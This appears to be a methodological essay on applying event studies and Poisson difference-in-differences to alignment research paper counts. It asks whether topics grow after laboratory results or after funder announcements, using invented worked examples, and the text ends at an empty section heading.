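# Event studies of alignment research around laboratory and funder announcements

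## The question and the event-study method

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is divided into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared method or problem. To measure an agenda, a researcher has to treat it as a topic and count the papers on it. An event study tracks an outcome, such as that count, before and after a dated event and compares it with an estimate of what it would have been without the event. Economists developed the method to study share prices and later applied it to laws, taxes and public programmes.

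In alignment research, the method addresses why papers on a topic multiply after laboratory and funder announcements. A company laboratory publishes a result, a funder offers money within a few months for work on the same topic or a closely related one, and papers on it multiply over the following year. The result may have convinced researchers that a method works, the money may have paid for work they would otherwise have skipped, or the topic may have been growing anyway. The raw count of papers would be much the same in each case.

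Three events at AI companies in 2023 and 2024 raise the puzzle for alignment. In October 2023 Anthropic published its monosemanticity paper, which used a sparse autoencoder to study the inside of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active, more interpretable features. In December 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment grants for outside researchers. Superalignment was its programme for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024.

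The answer affects how much anyone should infer from an agenda's growth. When many researchers with some knowledge of the field each spend a year following up a result, their choices are some evidence that the agenda is promising. Growth that follows money is weaker evidence, because a grant lowers the cost of working on a topic even for people whose opinion of it has not changed. It is probably still some evidence, since the funder had reasons for choosing the topic and some recipients may have thought well of it all along but lacked the means. Growth after a result is not clean evidence either, since researchers also follow fashions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what AI companies publish on safety and what their incentives favour, forecasts where companies will probably put their effort. It does not assess how promising each approach is, noting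 that research success is hard to predict in advance. That difficulty is a reason to study researchers' movements for hints.

Nobody appears to have published an event study of these three events; a search of preprints found none. There are simple counts of research activity. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, analysed the field's literature and found a significant increase since 2015. Such counts don't estimate what would have happened otherwise, and in a field that was already growing years earlier, almost any announcement will have more papers after it than before.

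### From share prices to research topics

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method back to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits from 1921 to 1931. In a split, a company issues extra shares to its owners in proportion to their holdings, so each share represents a smaller part of the company. Dolley found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. A tally like this can mislead because share prices in general may have been rising at the time.

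Later researchers therefore removed the market's movement. In the usual procedure, as MacKinlay describes it, the analyst fits a straight line relating a share's return to the market's, using, for example, the 120 trading days before the event. The line gives the share's normal return for each day around the event. The actual return minus the normal one is the abnormal return, which the analyst attributes to the event. A 1969 study by the economists Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll gave the method roughly the form it still has in finance. The textbook chapter *FFJR*, which replicates the study, describes the original sample as 940 stock splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959. The four economists numbered the months around each split relative to the month it took effect, which they labelled month 0.

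Event time is the number of months from an event, negative before it and positive after it. It lets an analyst line up a stock split from 1928 with one from 1955, or a laboratory's paper from October with a funder's announcement from December.

Outside finance, researchers now mostly use the method to evaluate policies. They work with panel data, which follow the same units over many periods. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (Shen, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) lists applications including the effects of bank deregulation on income distribution and of Castle Doctrine laws on homicide. These laws widen the right to use force in self-defence, and researchers use American states that had not passed one to estimate what would have happened without it in the states that had. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2023) distinguishes this design from the one in finance,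 which relies on high-frequency data and usually has no separate term for shocks that hit every unit in a given period.

A study of alignment agendas belongs with the policy studies. Its units are topics and its periods are months. An exposed topic is one that the event directly concerns, and a comparison topic is one that it does not. The analyst uses the comparison topic's path to judge how the exposed topic might have developed without the event, just as a study of share prices uses a market index. An estimated difference between the exposed and comparison topics is called a lead if it is for a period before the event and a lag if it is for a period after.

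### The regression

For counts of papers the standard model is

$$E[y_{at}] = \exp\Big(\alpha_a + \lambda_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k \, D_a \, 1[t - T = k]\Big)$$

Here $y_{at}$ is the number of papers on topic $a$ in month $t$, and $E[y_{at}]$ is its expected value. The term $\alpha_a$ is a constant for each topic that accounts for some topics always being bigger than others. The term $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each calendar month that accounts for whatever moves all topics together, such as a conference deadline or the growth of the whole field. $D_a$ equals 1 for an exposed topic and 0 for a comparison topic. $T$ is the month of the event, so $t - T$ is event time, and $1[t - T = k]$ equals 1 in the month that lies $k$ months from the event and 0 otherwise. The study aims to estimate the coefficients $\beta_k$, which are called leads when $k < 0$ and lags when $k \geq 0$.

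The sum leaves out $k = -1$, the month before the event, which serves as the baseline. If the sum included every month, the terms for an exposed topic would add up to a constant, and the regression could not separate that constant from $\alpha_a$. Each $\beta_k$ measures the exposed topic's change from the baseline month, minus the change in the comparison topics.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An exposed topic has 10 papers in the month before the event and 16 in the month six months after it. Over the same stretch a comparison topic goes from 20 papers to 24. With only one topic of each kind, the model reduces to a subtraction of logarithms:

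$$\beta_6 = \ln\frac{16}{10} - \ln\frac{24}{20} = 0.470 - 0.182 = 0.288$$

Since $e^{0.288}$ is about 1.33, the exposed topic is about 33% above its expected level. The paper counts give the same result without logarithms. The comparison topic grew by 20%, and the same growth would have taken the exposed topic from 10 papers to 12. It reached 16, which is a third more than 12. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown growth of 60%.

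*Logs with zeros?* (2022), an econometrics paper that sets out this kind of regression, applies the same steps to a real case. Tariffs on trade between Mozambique and South Africa fell in 2008, and the economist Sequeira had asked whether bribes to customs officers fell with them. On products covered by the tariff cut, the average bribe fell from 10,527 to 465 meticais, Mozambique's currency. On other products, it fell 75%, from 4,742 to 1,172. The same proportional drop would have brought the average bribe on covered products down to 2,602, and the actual 465 is 82% below that. The regression gives the same answer, since its coefficient is −1.722 and $e^{-1.722} - 1$ is −0.82.

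The exponential form assumes that, without the announcement, both topics would have grown by the same percentage. A simpler version of the method uses differences in paper counts and assumes they would have grown by the same number of papers. Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, write this version, for two groups and two periods, as the gap between the groups afterwards minus the gap beforehand. For the invented topics that is $(16 - 24) - (10 - 20) = 2$ papers. The comparison topic gained four papers, so the exposed topic's expected level is 14 instead of 12, and the effect shrinks from 33% to 14%. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) describes this dependence on scale as a well-known limitation of the approach.

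For research topics, equal percentage changes seem the better guess. When a field grows, a topic with 200 papers a year will usually gain more papers than a topic with 20. *Using Poisson Regression for Difference-in-Differences* points out that the subtraction can also predict a negative count. If a comparison topic fell from 20 papers to 14, the subtraction would predict that an exposed topic with 3 papers should have fallen to −3.

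Taking logs also fails for small topics, because they have no papers in some months and zero has no logarithm. Researchers often add one to every count before taking logs. *Logs with zeros?* shows that this can make the estimate depend heavily on the units. In the bribery data, the estimated coefficient was −3.7 with bribes in meticais and −0.11 with the same bribes in thousands of US dollars. The exponential model doesn't require adding one, because it expresses the expected count as an exponential, and the expected count can be above zero even when the actual count is zero. Poisson regression, a standard technique for counts, estimates this model directly.

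### Two assumptions

The 33% in the example is the effect of the event only if two assumptions hold, and no regression can prove either of them.

Parallel trends is the assumption that the exposed and comparison topics would have changed in step without the event. In the exponential model, this means they would have grown at the same percentage rate (*Proportional Treatment Effects in Staggered Settings*, 2025). Nobody observes how the topics would have changed if the event had not taken place.

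There is good reason to doubt that AI safety topics would grow at the same rate in the absence of an announcement. *Whose Safety?* (2026) groups safety papers by topic and tracks each group's share. From 2020 to 2025, the share of work on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. If an event study of interpretability used those two years as its before and after, interpretability would be about 17 times its expected level with agent foundations as the comparison, but about 83% below it with the robustness group. An analyst could therefore get very different answers by choosing a different comparison topic. (Using shares instead of counts doesn't change these results, because the total number of papers cancels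 out.) The shares are unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers, and the period includes all three events, so the events themselves could have caused some of the divergence. *Whose Safety?* attributes the shift mainly to the spread of large language models and deployed chat systems, a background change that would affect topics by different amounts.

The leads offer a partial check. If the topics were growing at the same rate before the event, the leads should be close to zero, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, likens them to a placebo test, because an apparent effect before the event must have some other source. In the invented example, if the exposed topic had 8 papers four months before the event and the comparison topic had 16, both grew by 25% up to the baseline month and the lead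 is zero. But if the comparison topic already had 20 papers, the lead is $\ln(8/10) - \ln(20/20) = -0.223$. The exposed topic then gained 25% on the comparison topic in three months, all before the event. Seven more months at that pace would have produced a relative gain of about 68%, twice the supposed effect of 33%.

Leads near zero do not rule out differing trends before the event, because tests for such differences often lack the power to detect them, according to *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a set of guidelines for applied economists. The problem is worse for small research topics. A topic that averages ten papers a month will often have seven or thirteen by chance, and variation of that size can mask a modest difference in trend. This check was impossible in the bribery study because its data covered only one year before the tariffs fell.

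The other assumption is no anticipation, which means that expecting the event does not change people's behaviour before it happens. In Roth and Sant'Anna's example, a unit's outcome in period two must not depend on whether its treatment will begin in period three or period four.

The date assigned to an event can easily differ from the date the news came out, as the 1969 study of stock splits shows. Month 0 in that study was the month in which a split took effect, but companies announce splits in advance. In a random sample of 52 of the splits, the median gap between announcement and effective date was 44.5 days, so *FFJR* places the typical announcement in month −2. Investors who responded at once therefore did so well before month 0.

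Something similar could happen to an alignment topic if word of a coming grant programme reached researchers and some held back finished drafts to fit them to the call. If that lowered the exposed topic's count in the baseline month from 10 papers to 8, the rise to 16 would look like a doubling, and the estimated effect would increase from 33% to 67%. Early news of a laboratory's result could instead make the estimate too low, by drawing people into the topic before publication and raising the baseline. An analyst who knows roughly when the news got out can move the event date back to that point, as Borusyak and colleagues note. The data must still include some period before any anticipation to serve as the exposed topic's baseline.

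A lead coefficient can differ from zero because a topic was already growing faster than the comparison topics for reasons unrelated to the announcement, or because its researchers heard about the announcement early. The coefficient alone is therefore not enough to determine which assumption has failed.

### Choosing comparisons when there are several events

The regression above has a single event date, but the three alignment events fall on three different dates. Econometricians have found that pooling such events in the usual regression to estimate one average effect can mislead, because the regression uses units that have already had their event as comparisons for units whose event comes later. Borusyak and colleagues call these forbidden comparisons and work out the smallest case, in which unit A has its event in period 2 and unit B in period 3. The pooled estimate equals A's effect in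 period 2, plus half of B's effect in period 3, minus half of A's effect in period 3. In an invented example, if A's event adds 2 papers to topic A in period 2 and 6 in period 3, and B's event adds 2 papers to topic B in period 3, the estimate is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, although every effect is positive. *Proportional Treatment Effects in Staggered Settings* shows that the Poisson version of the regression has the same problem.

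Running a separate regression for each event removes the problem if none of the three events affects the comparison topics. Borusyak and colleagues recommend another remedy: fit the topic and month constants using only observations that no event has yet affected, use them to predict what the exposed topics would have done without the events, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. This still works best when some topics are never affected by any event. Without such topics, the leads and lags are not well defined. Borusyak and colleagues illustrate this with two units that grow along straight lines and have their events at different times. The data are equally consistent with the events having no effect and both units sharing a trend, or with the whole rise consisting of anticipation and effects of the events.

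Suitable comparison topics may be hard to find in alignment research. Topics close to the exposed one probably share its trend, but an announcement about one alignment agenda can easily affect its neighbours. Topics from other parts of machine learning are less likely to be affected, but also less likely to have grown at the same rate. Researchers can also move from the comparison topic to the exposed one, which breaks another condition that Shen and colleagues state, that one unit's event does not change another unit's outcome. In the invented example, suppose the comparison topic would have reached 26 papers but lost two of them to the exposed topic. Without the event, the exposed topic would then have been expected to grow by 30%, to 13 papers, so the true effect was 23%, while the regression estimate is 33%. In a small field, where a few groups produce much of the work on a topic, such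 moves could account for a good part of any measured effect.

### Why papers react more slowly than share prices

Fama notes that many event studies of share prices look at returns over only a few days around a cleanly dated event. MacKinlay's illustration, on quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, uses 41 days, 20 on each side of the announcement. A short window is enough because share prices reflect expected future earnings. Buyers who learn today that a company will earn more next year will pay more for its shares today, so the price can move before the company has done anything. MacKinlay contrasts this with direct measures of productivity, which may need many months or even years of observation.

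Paper counts respond slowly to an event. A researcher persuaded by a result still has to finish or drop current work, reproduce the method, run experiments and write them up. The completion lag, the time from starting a project to posting its first public paper, varies between projects, so even if everyone decided to switch on the same day, their papers would appear over many months. Funding adds steps before the research starts: the application, the funder's decision, the transfer of funds and sometimes the hiring of a student. In a study of papers, the estimated effects at the first few lags may therefore be close to zero even when the event changed many researchers' plans.

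Long windows also weaken the study. A share's normal return over three days is small, so a poor estimate of it does little harm. But a research topic can double in eighteen months without the event, so the result depends heavily on whether the comparison topics give the right growth rate. Other events also fall within a long window. Anthropic's paper and OpenAI's grants came only two months apart, so a project begun in response to the paper in October 2023 and posted six months later counts at event time 6 for the paper and event time 4 for the grants.

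## What timing patterns results and money predict

An event study of research topics counts papers, but announcements act on researchers' decisions to start projects. When the extra papers appear depends on when the extra projects start and on how long they take. A simple model keeps the two apart:

$$P(t) = \sum_{s \le t} S(s)\, f(t - s)$$

Here $P(t)$ is the number of papers on a topic posted in month $t$, $S(s)$ is the number of projects started in month $s$, and $f(k)$ is the share of projects with a completion lag of $k$ months. The formula adds up the papers due in month $t$ from projects started in every earlier month. If some projects never lead to a paper, the shares add up to less than one.

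A result event is the publication of a finding or method that changes what researchers think is true or workable. People can act on it as soon as they read it, so project starts rise at once. A money event is an announcement that adds or removes grants, salaries or compute for a topic. A grant programme has four main dates: the announcement, the application deadline, the award and the end of funding. Few people can start a project before they have the money, so most of the extra starts should come around the award.

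### An invented example

Suppose 20% of projects finish after 3 months, 50% after 6 and 30% after 9. A result published in month 0 adds 10 project starts in each of months 0, 1 and 2. A grant programme announced in month 0 makes its awards three months later, which adds 30 starts in month 3. The last column of the table shows the effect of the same published result if every project takes twice as long.

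| Month | Extra papers from the result | Extra papers from the grants | Extra papers from the result, lags doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 2 a month | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 7–8 | 5 a month | 0 | 2 a month |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 10–11 | 3 a month | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 13–14 | 0 | 0 | 5 a month |
| 15–17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18–20 | 0 | 0 | 3 a month |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 |

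With the shorter lags, extra papers in months 3 to 5 suggest the result prompted them, because no project begun at the award could have finished by then. With the longer lags, the first papers prompted by the result also arrive in month 6. An analyst who sees the first extra papers in month 6 cannot tell whether they came from slow projects prompted by the result or fast projects funded by the grant, unless evidence other than the paper count shows how long projects take.

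More data on when papers appear would not help distinguish the result from the grants. If all 30 of the result's projects had started in month 0, with 6 taking 6 months, 15 taking 9 months and 9 taking 12 months, the same number of papers would have appeared in each month as with the grants. In general, starting every project a few months earlier and lengthening every lag by the same amount leaves $P(t)$ unchanged.

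The analyst also needs a precise estimate of the lag to distinguish the effect of a result from that of grants. The average arrival month of the extra papers is the average start month plus the average lag, which is 6.3 months in the example. The average is therefore month 7.3 for the result and month 9.3 for the grants, so an error of two months in the average lag would be enough to confuse them. The grants' papers arrive in three separate months only because the example allows just three lags. Real lags would blur these spikes. Even in the example, the standard deviation of the arrival times is 2.1 months for the grants and 2.3 for the result, so starting all the projects in one month hardly makes the papers more concentrated.

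### How long a machine learning project takes

No one seems to have published a measurement of completion lags in machine learning. Papers give the date they appeared but hardly ever the date the work began, and most omit the date of the experiments. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models and found an evaluation date in only 18.4% of 4,757 full texts, and in 5% of those on coding. Where the date was missing, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they varied this assumed delay from zero to a full year, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available fell from 14.84 to 3.83 points on an index of model capability. An event study that guessed its completion lag could be wrong by a similar factor.

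The age of the models researchers test gives some indirect evidence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median preprint tested a model released one quarter earlier. For the middle half of preprints, the gap ranged from one to three quarters. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 records and found that the newest model was typically about nine months old when a record appeared.

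Neither figure measures how long a project took. A team may begin before a model comes out and add it later, which makes the project look faster than it was, or choose a model that is already a year old, which makes it look slower. In the medical data, the choice of old models, rather than slow trials, could account for most of the figure. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, but most of the trials tested systems that their developers had discontinued. Among studies of model families still under development, the trials were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them.

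Citation delays show how quickly researchers learn of new work. According to *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020), AI preprints from 2000 to 2007 mostly received their first citation after around 1.5 years. For preprints from 2019, the average was about two and a half months if the paper also had an official publication and about six weeks if it did not. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the 2019 preprints had had little time to receive a late first citation. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports an average of about nine months for computer systems papers. However, a citation takes much less work than a project, and an author can add one to a finished draft the day before posting it.

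Astronomers have measured the delay between data and publication more directly. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) reports how long Hubble Space Telescope observing programmes took to go from their last observation to their first refereed paper. Half had published within about 2.1 years in the early observing cycles and within about 1.6 years in recent ones, and 80% had published within about 3.8 years. Machine learning is surely faster, and the Hubble times include peer review, but some machine learning projects probably also take much longer than the typical one.

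A typical lag of anywhere from three months to a year would fit this evidence, which is a wide range given that the invented result and grants differ by two months on average. An analyst could narrow it by asking authors when they began or by checking the first entries in the papers' code repositories.

Lags also depend on the calendar, because researchers aim for conference deadlines and projects begun in different months can appear together. *Scienceography* (2012) found that uploads of computer science papers peaked in June and September. In an exploratory comparison for 2020 and 2021, *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) found that energy use on a computing cluster at MIT tended to rise ahead of months with many deadlines, although warm weather may explain some of the rise. The month constants in the regression remove such peaks if the exposed and comparison topics share conferences. If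 they don't, a deadline can cause bunching that looks like the effect of an award.

### From the call to the first funded paper

For grants, the analyst also needs the interval between the announcement and the money's arrival, which can be long in biology. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) estimates that a postdoctoral researcher needs about two months to write a successful proposal for a K99, a career award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and that the money can take another nine months to arrive. Someone who began writing on the day the call opened might not have the money until month 11. With the lags of the invented example, the first paper would then follow in month 14.

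Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, tracked publications from grants by the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Output typically peaked two to four years after a grant began, but about 35% of NSF grants and 25% of NIH grants that started in 2011 produced at least half of their 14-year total of papers within a year. These figures do not measure the time to the first paper, and a grant that led to only one or two papers can easily reach half within a year. They also suggest that some early papers came from work that was under way before the grant. If so, counting every paper that acknowledges a grant would overstate how many projects the money started.

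Money may also change the completion lag. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors how a hypothetical grant of randomly chosen size and length would affect their work. Larger and longer grants made them less inclined to focus on speed, but realistic changes in size or length moved the answers by only one or two percentage points. The survey compares one grant with another, so it doesn't show whether researchers with a grant are slower than researchers without one.

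A grant can also speed up work that was already in progress, for instance by paying for compute. If 10 papers due in month 9 come out in month 6 instead, the grant adds 10 to the count for month 6 and removes 10 from the count for month 9. A study that ended in month 8 would show 10 extra papers, although nobody had started a new project.

### The predicted patterns

The table lists the model's predictions for each explanation, including the possibility that the topic was growing anyway. Nobody has measured these patterns for alignment research.

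| | Response to a result | Response to money | Growth that was under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Near zero, unless news leaked well ahead | Near zero before the announcement; a dip or a rise is possible between announcement and award | The exposed topic is already gaining on the comparison topics |
| First response | One short completion lag after publication | One short completion lag after the award, or earlier if applicants do pilot work | No change of pace at the event |
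| Bunching | Weak, since people hear of the result and become free at different times | Stronger, since many projects start at the award | Follows the usual conference calendar |
| Persistence | Lasts while the method keeps yielding findings | Fades after funding ends, unless people stay in the topic | Continues at the earlier rate |
| Who responds | People close to the method, whether or not they can get the money | People who can get the money, mainly applicants and winners | No particular group |

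The last row depends on exposure, which is how strongly an event affects a given researcher. Researchers are more exposed to a result if they already have the code and skills to start work right away, and more exposed to a grant if they are eligible for it. This row is probably the most useful because the analyst can compare more and less exposed researchers over the same months. If both groups take about equally long to finish a project, the analyst doesn't need to know how long that is.

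Persistence does not reliably distinguish the effect of a result from that of money. A result can turn out to be a dead end, and then its effect fades like that of a grant. Grants can pay to train students who stay with the topic for years. The completion lag also delays the fade. Suppose grants add 10 starts a month from month 3 to month 14 and then end. With the lags in the example, extra papers build up to 10 a month by month 12 and stay there through month 17. They fall to 8 a month for the next three months and to 3 a month for the three after that, ending with month 23. A study that ended in month 17 would show no decline, although the last funded project began three months earlier.

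### Leaks, proposals and pilot work

People often learn of an event early, but this may not show up in the leads. Suppose a talk reveals the invented result two months before publication and 10 of its 30 projects start then, in month −2. Their papers arrive in months 1, 4 and 7, so every lead is zero. The only sign of the leak is two papers in month 1, which is too early for projects begun in month 0 because the shortest lag in the example is three months. For the same reason, news has to leak more than three months ahead for any paper it prompts to appear before the event.

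Applicants usually know about grant money well before it arrives. Myers and Tham posed their hypothetical grant as a sudden windfall, and they point out that such windfalls are rare because researchers usually choose which grants to pursue. If the analyst dates the event from the award, changes in applicants' behaviour before that date break the assumption of no anticipation. Dating the event from the announcement avoids this problem if the funder kept the programme quiet until then.

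Writing proposals takes time away from research, so it can lower the baseline just as held-back drafts can. Suppose a topic has 10 papers a month, 4 of them by future applicants. If those applicants all stop other work for two months, the count drops to 6 in each month. An analyst who used one of those months as the baseline would mistake the return to 10 for a 67% increase caused by the awards.

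Pilot work has the opposite effect, because applicants may run small studies to strengthen their proposals and have a reason to publish them quickly. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* notes that a K99 application is much more competitive if the applicant already has a publication, and that applicants cannot list a manuscript still in submission. In the invented example, 10 pilot projects begun at the announcement would add 2 papers in month 3, 5 in month 6 and 3 in month 9. The month 3 papers would look just like the first response to a result, even though the prospect of money prompted them. Early papers can therefore show that the awards did not cause a response, but not that the grant programme had no part in it. If losing applicants then drop the topic, the number of papers should fall back some months after the awards, which a result would not explain.

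### Funders that follow results, and results that money paid for

Suppose the result in month 0 persuades a funder to announce grants in month 2 and award them in month 5. The awards add 30 starts, whose papers appear in months 8, 11 and 14. Projects prompted directly by the result lead to another 30 papers, in months 3 to 11. A study that dated its event from the grant announcement would attribute all 60 papers to the grants, twice the true number. The error would not show up in the leads, which would be zero because the projects prompted by the result had begun but not yet led to papers. The early papers do provide a clue, since 16 of the 60 appear in months 3 to 7, before any project begun at the award could finish.

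In *Who Leads Whom*, Shi, Nallapati and colleagues examined whether papers or grants came first in computer science between 1991 and 2008. They sorted the abstracts of about 471,000 papers and 17,000 NSF grants into 150 topics, using a statistical model that groups words that tend to occur together. For each topic, they calculated its yearly share of the papers and of the grants, then shifted one series against the other until the rises and falls matched best. Papers led grants in 49 topics, lagged behind them in 67, and moved at about the same time in the other 34. Papers were two years ahead of grants in security and cryptography and three years behind them in neural networks.

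So neither order is unusual by this measure. But most of the publications came from journals, which can take a year or more to print a paper, so in some of the 67 topics the research may have come before the grants. Two series can also match at some time shift because something else, such as a new kind of hardware, moved both.

Economists sometimes defend an event study by arguing that the timing of the events was as good as random. Roth and Sant'Anna define this to mean that every possible assignment of the event dates to the units was equally likely. With three topics and three dates, all six possible orders would have been equally likely. They mention a study of US Social Security office closures in which some characteristics predicted whether an office would close, but none consistently predicted when. A funder that waits for a persuasive result violates this condition, because the result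 helps determine both the topic and the date.

Funding also follows earlier funding. In *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017), the best predictor of a topic's funding in 2011–2013 was its funding in 2008–2010, which accounted for about 70% of the variation, partly because many grants ran through both periods. More prominent topics also received more funding, though this may only be because larger topics get more money. A new grant for a topic with a history of grants is a poor event to study because some of the growth after it may come from the older money.

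Money can also produce the result. Suppose a funder pays one group in month −12, the group publishes its result in month 0, and other researchers follow. The paper count hardly moves until month 3, so an analyst would attribute the rise to the result. The result does explain why the followers changed topic, but a funder measuring what its money achieved should count their papers too, because without the money there might have been no result to follow. This is particularly hard to study when the money is spent inside a company, because such spending usually has no public award date.

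### Comparisons that separate the two

Several of these problems become smaller if the analyst compares people or topics that the result reached equally but the money did not.

One such comparison is between researchers who were eligible for a grant and researchers who were not, all of whom could read the result. Suppose eligible researchers go from 20 papers on the topic to 35 over some period, and ineligible ones go from 20 to 26. The ineligible group's 30% growth reflects the result and anything else that affected the whole topic. The same growth would have taken the eligible group to 26, so the other 9 papers are the estimated effect of the money. This assumes that both groups would have responded equally to the result, which can easily be false. For example, if only university researchers can apply, the ineligible group consists largely of company staff, who may have more compute and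 so adopt a new method sooner. People in the two groups may also write papers together, which spreads the money's effect to both.

Rejected applicants may be a better comparison for funded ones, because both wanted to work on the topic enough to write a proposal. Say a funder supports 30 of 100 applicants, and within 18 months 24 of the 30 funded applicants (80%) and 28 of the 70 rejected ones (40%) publish on the topic. If the groups were otherwise alike, 12 of the funded applicants would have published anyway, and the money accounts for the other 12. The groups probably differ somewhat, though, since funders try to pick the strongest proposals. An analyst who has the reviewers' scores can compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it.

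The data are hard to get because unfunded proposals are usually confidential, and Qian and colleagues had to rely on internal records from two American universities. The comparison also misses part of the effect of money. Everyone in it saw the call and wrote a proposal, so if the call drew all 100 people to the topic, comparing them would not show that effect. The 28 rejected applicants who published might have done so because of the result, or because the call had got them started. Myers and Tham conclude from their survey that grant design matters more for who seeks the money than for what recipients do with it. If the same is true of calls in alignment, a study limited to applicants could miss most of a call's effect.

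Comparing topics instead of people can recover some of this. The analyst compares topics named in the call with equally promising topics that the funder left out. To avoid hindsight, promise has to be judged using data from before the call, for example from a survey of researchers or by matching topics on size and recent growth. But researchers may also take a well-informed funder's choice of topic as a sign that it is worth working on, and join even without a grant. This is plausible, since *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) reports that prizewinning topics grew strongly while their NIH funding stayed level. Ineligible researchers can help separate the two effects, because they see the endorsement but cannot get the money. If they also move towards the named topics and away from the omitted ones, the endorsement probably explains part of the shift.

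### When money permits a response to a result

The result and the money may be complements rather than rival explanations. A result can convince researchers who have no money to follow it up, and a later grant lets them do so. If neither would have produced much growth alone, it makes little sense to ask what share of the growth belongs to each.

An event study can look for this by allowing an interaction, which is a difference between the joint effect of two causes and what their separate effects would lead one to expect. Take four groups of researchers who each wrote 10 papers on the topic in the year before both events, and suppose these are their counts for a year late enough to include funded papers:

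| | Ineligible for the grants | Eligible for the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the method | 10 | 12 |
| Close to the method | 12 | 24 |

Closeness alone raises the count by 20%, and so does eligibility alone. If the two effects simply multiplied, researchers with both would write $10 \times 1.2 \times 1.2 = 14.4$ papers. They write 24. In the exponential model this requires an extra term:

$$E[y] = \exp(\alpha + \beta_R R + \beta_M M + \beta_{RM} R M)$$

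$R$ equals 1 for researchers close to the method, $M$ equals 1 for those eligible for the money, and both are otherwise 0. The interaction is

$$\beta_{RM} = \ln\frac{24 \times 10}{12 \times 12} = 0.511$$

and $e^{0.511}$ is 1.67, the ratio of 24 to 14.4.

These numbers also show why credit cannot be divided between the result and the money. From a baseline of 10 papers, whichever is added first brings 2 more papers, and the other then brings 12. The total increase is 14 in either order, and the data cannot determine which order is right.

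If the result and the money are complements, researchers close to the method would respond only a little in the months after the result, because most of them could not afford to. The large rise would come one completion lag after the award, mainly among eligible researchers close to the method. If the money worked without the result, the percentage rise after the award should be about as large among eligible researchers far from the method as among those close to it.

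The difficulty is the number of papers this takes. If each count in the table varies by chance as a Poisson variable does, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{24}} = 0.555$$

which is larger than the estimate itself. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to about 5, so the same data would fit a strong complementarity, no interaction at all, or money and the result partly standing in for each other. With ten times as many papers in every group the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.4, but that would mean 580 papers in a single year from four groups of researchers on one topic.

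## Counting research activity and testing for a break

Few alignment agendas could supply 580 papers in a year. For a public tracker from 2026, a language model classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract, covering everything accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. It classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. Interpretability, the largest topic, had 657 papers over the whole period, while AI control, the study of safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned, had nine. An analyst who needs more observations, or needs to detect a response earlier, has to count other things as well.

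### What to count

| Outcome | What its date marks | Delay after a researcher switches topic | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | The day of posting | One completion lag | Work that nobody writes up; research that companies keep private |
| Accepted papers | A submission deadline or an acceptance | One completion lag, a wait for the next deadline, then months of review | Rejected papers, workshop papers, reports and blog posts |
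| Forum posts | The day of posting | Days to months | Researchers who don't use forums; large differences in size and quality |
| Code | The first entry in a repository, or its release | Short for the first entry, about one completion lag for the release | Private repositories; copies released without their history |
| Job moves | The start of a job, or the first paper with a new affiliation | A hiring round, plus a completion lag if the date comes from papers | People who change topic but not employer; people who stop publishing |

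Preprints are probably the best main outcome to count. They have an exact date, usually come out before peer review ends and include papers that conferences reject. Forum posts can appear within days of a result, but they range from a paragraph of speculation to a finished study, so a simple count of them means little.

Job moves matter most when a team closes or a new one starts hiring, because people change employer before their papers change. Researchers often trace moves through the affiliations on papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this kind, which found that 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions went to industry. This method dates moves late, since someone who changes jobs in January and next publishes in September seems to have moved in September. It also misses the moves of people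 who never publish again.

None of these outcomes reliably captures research that companies do not publish, and the amount they withhold varies by topic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that interpretability work is fairly unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness work could help attackers get round a defence. If a company team moved from interpretability to robustness, it might stop publishing interpretability papers and publish nothing in their place.

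### What the conference counts show

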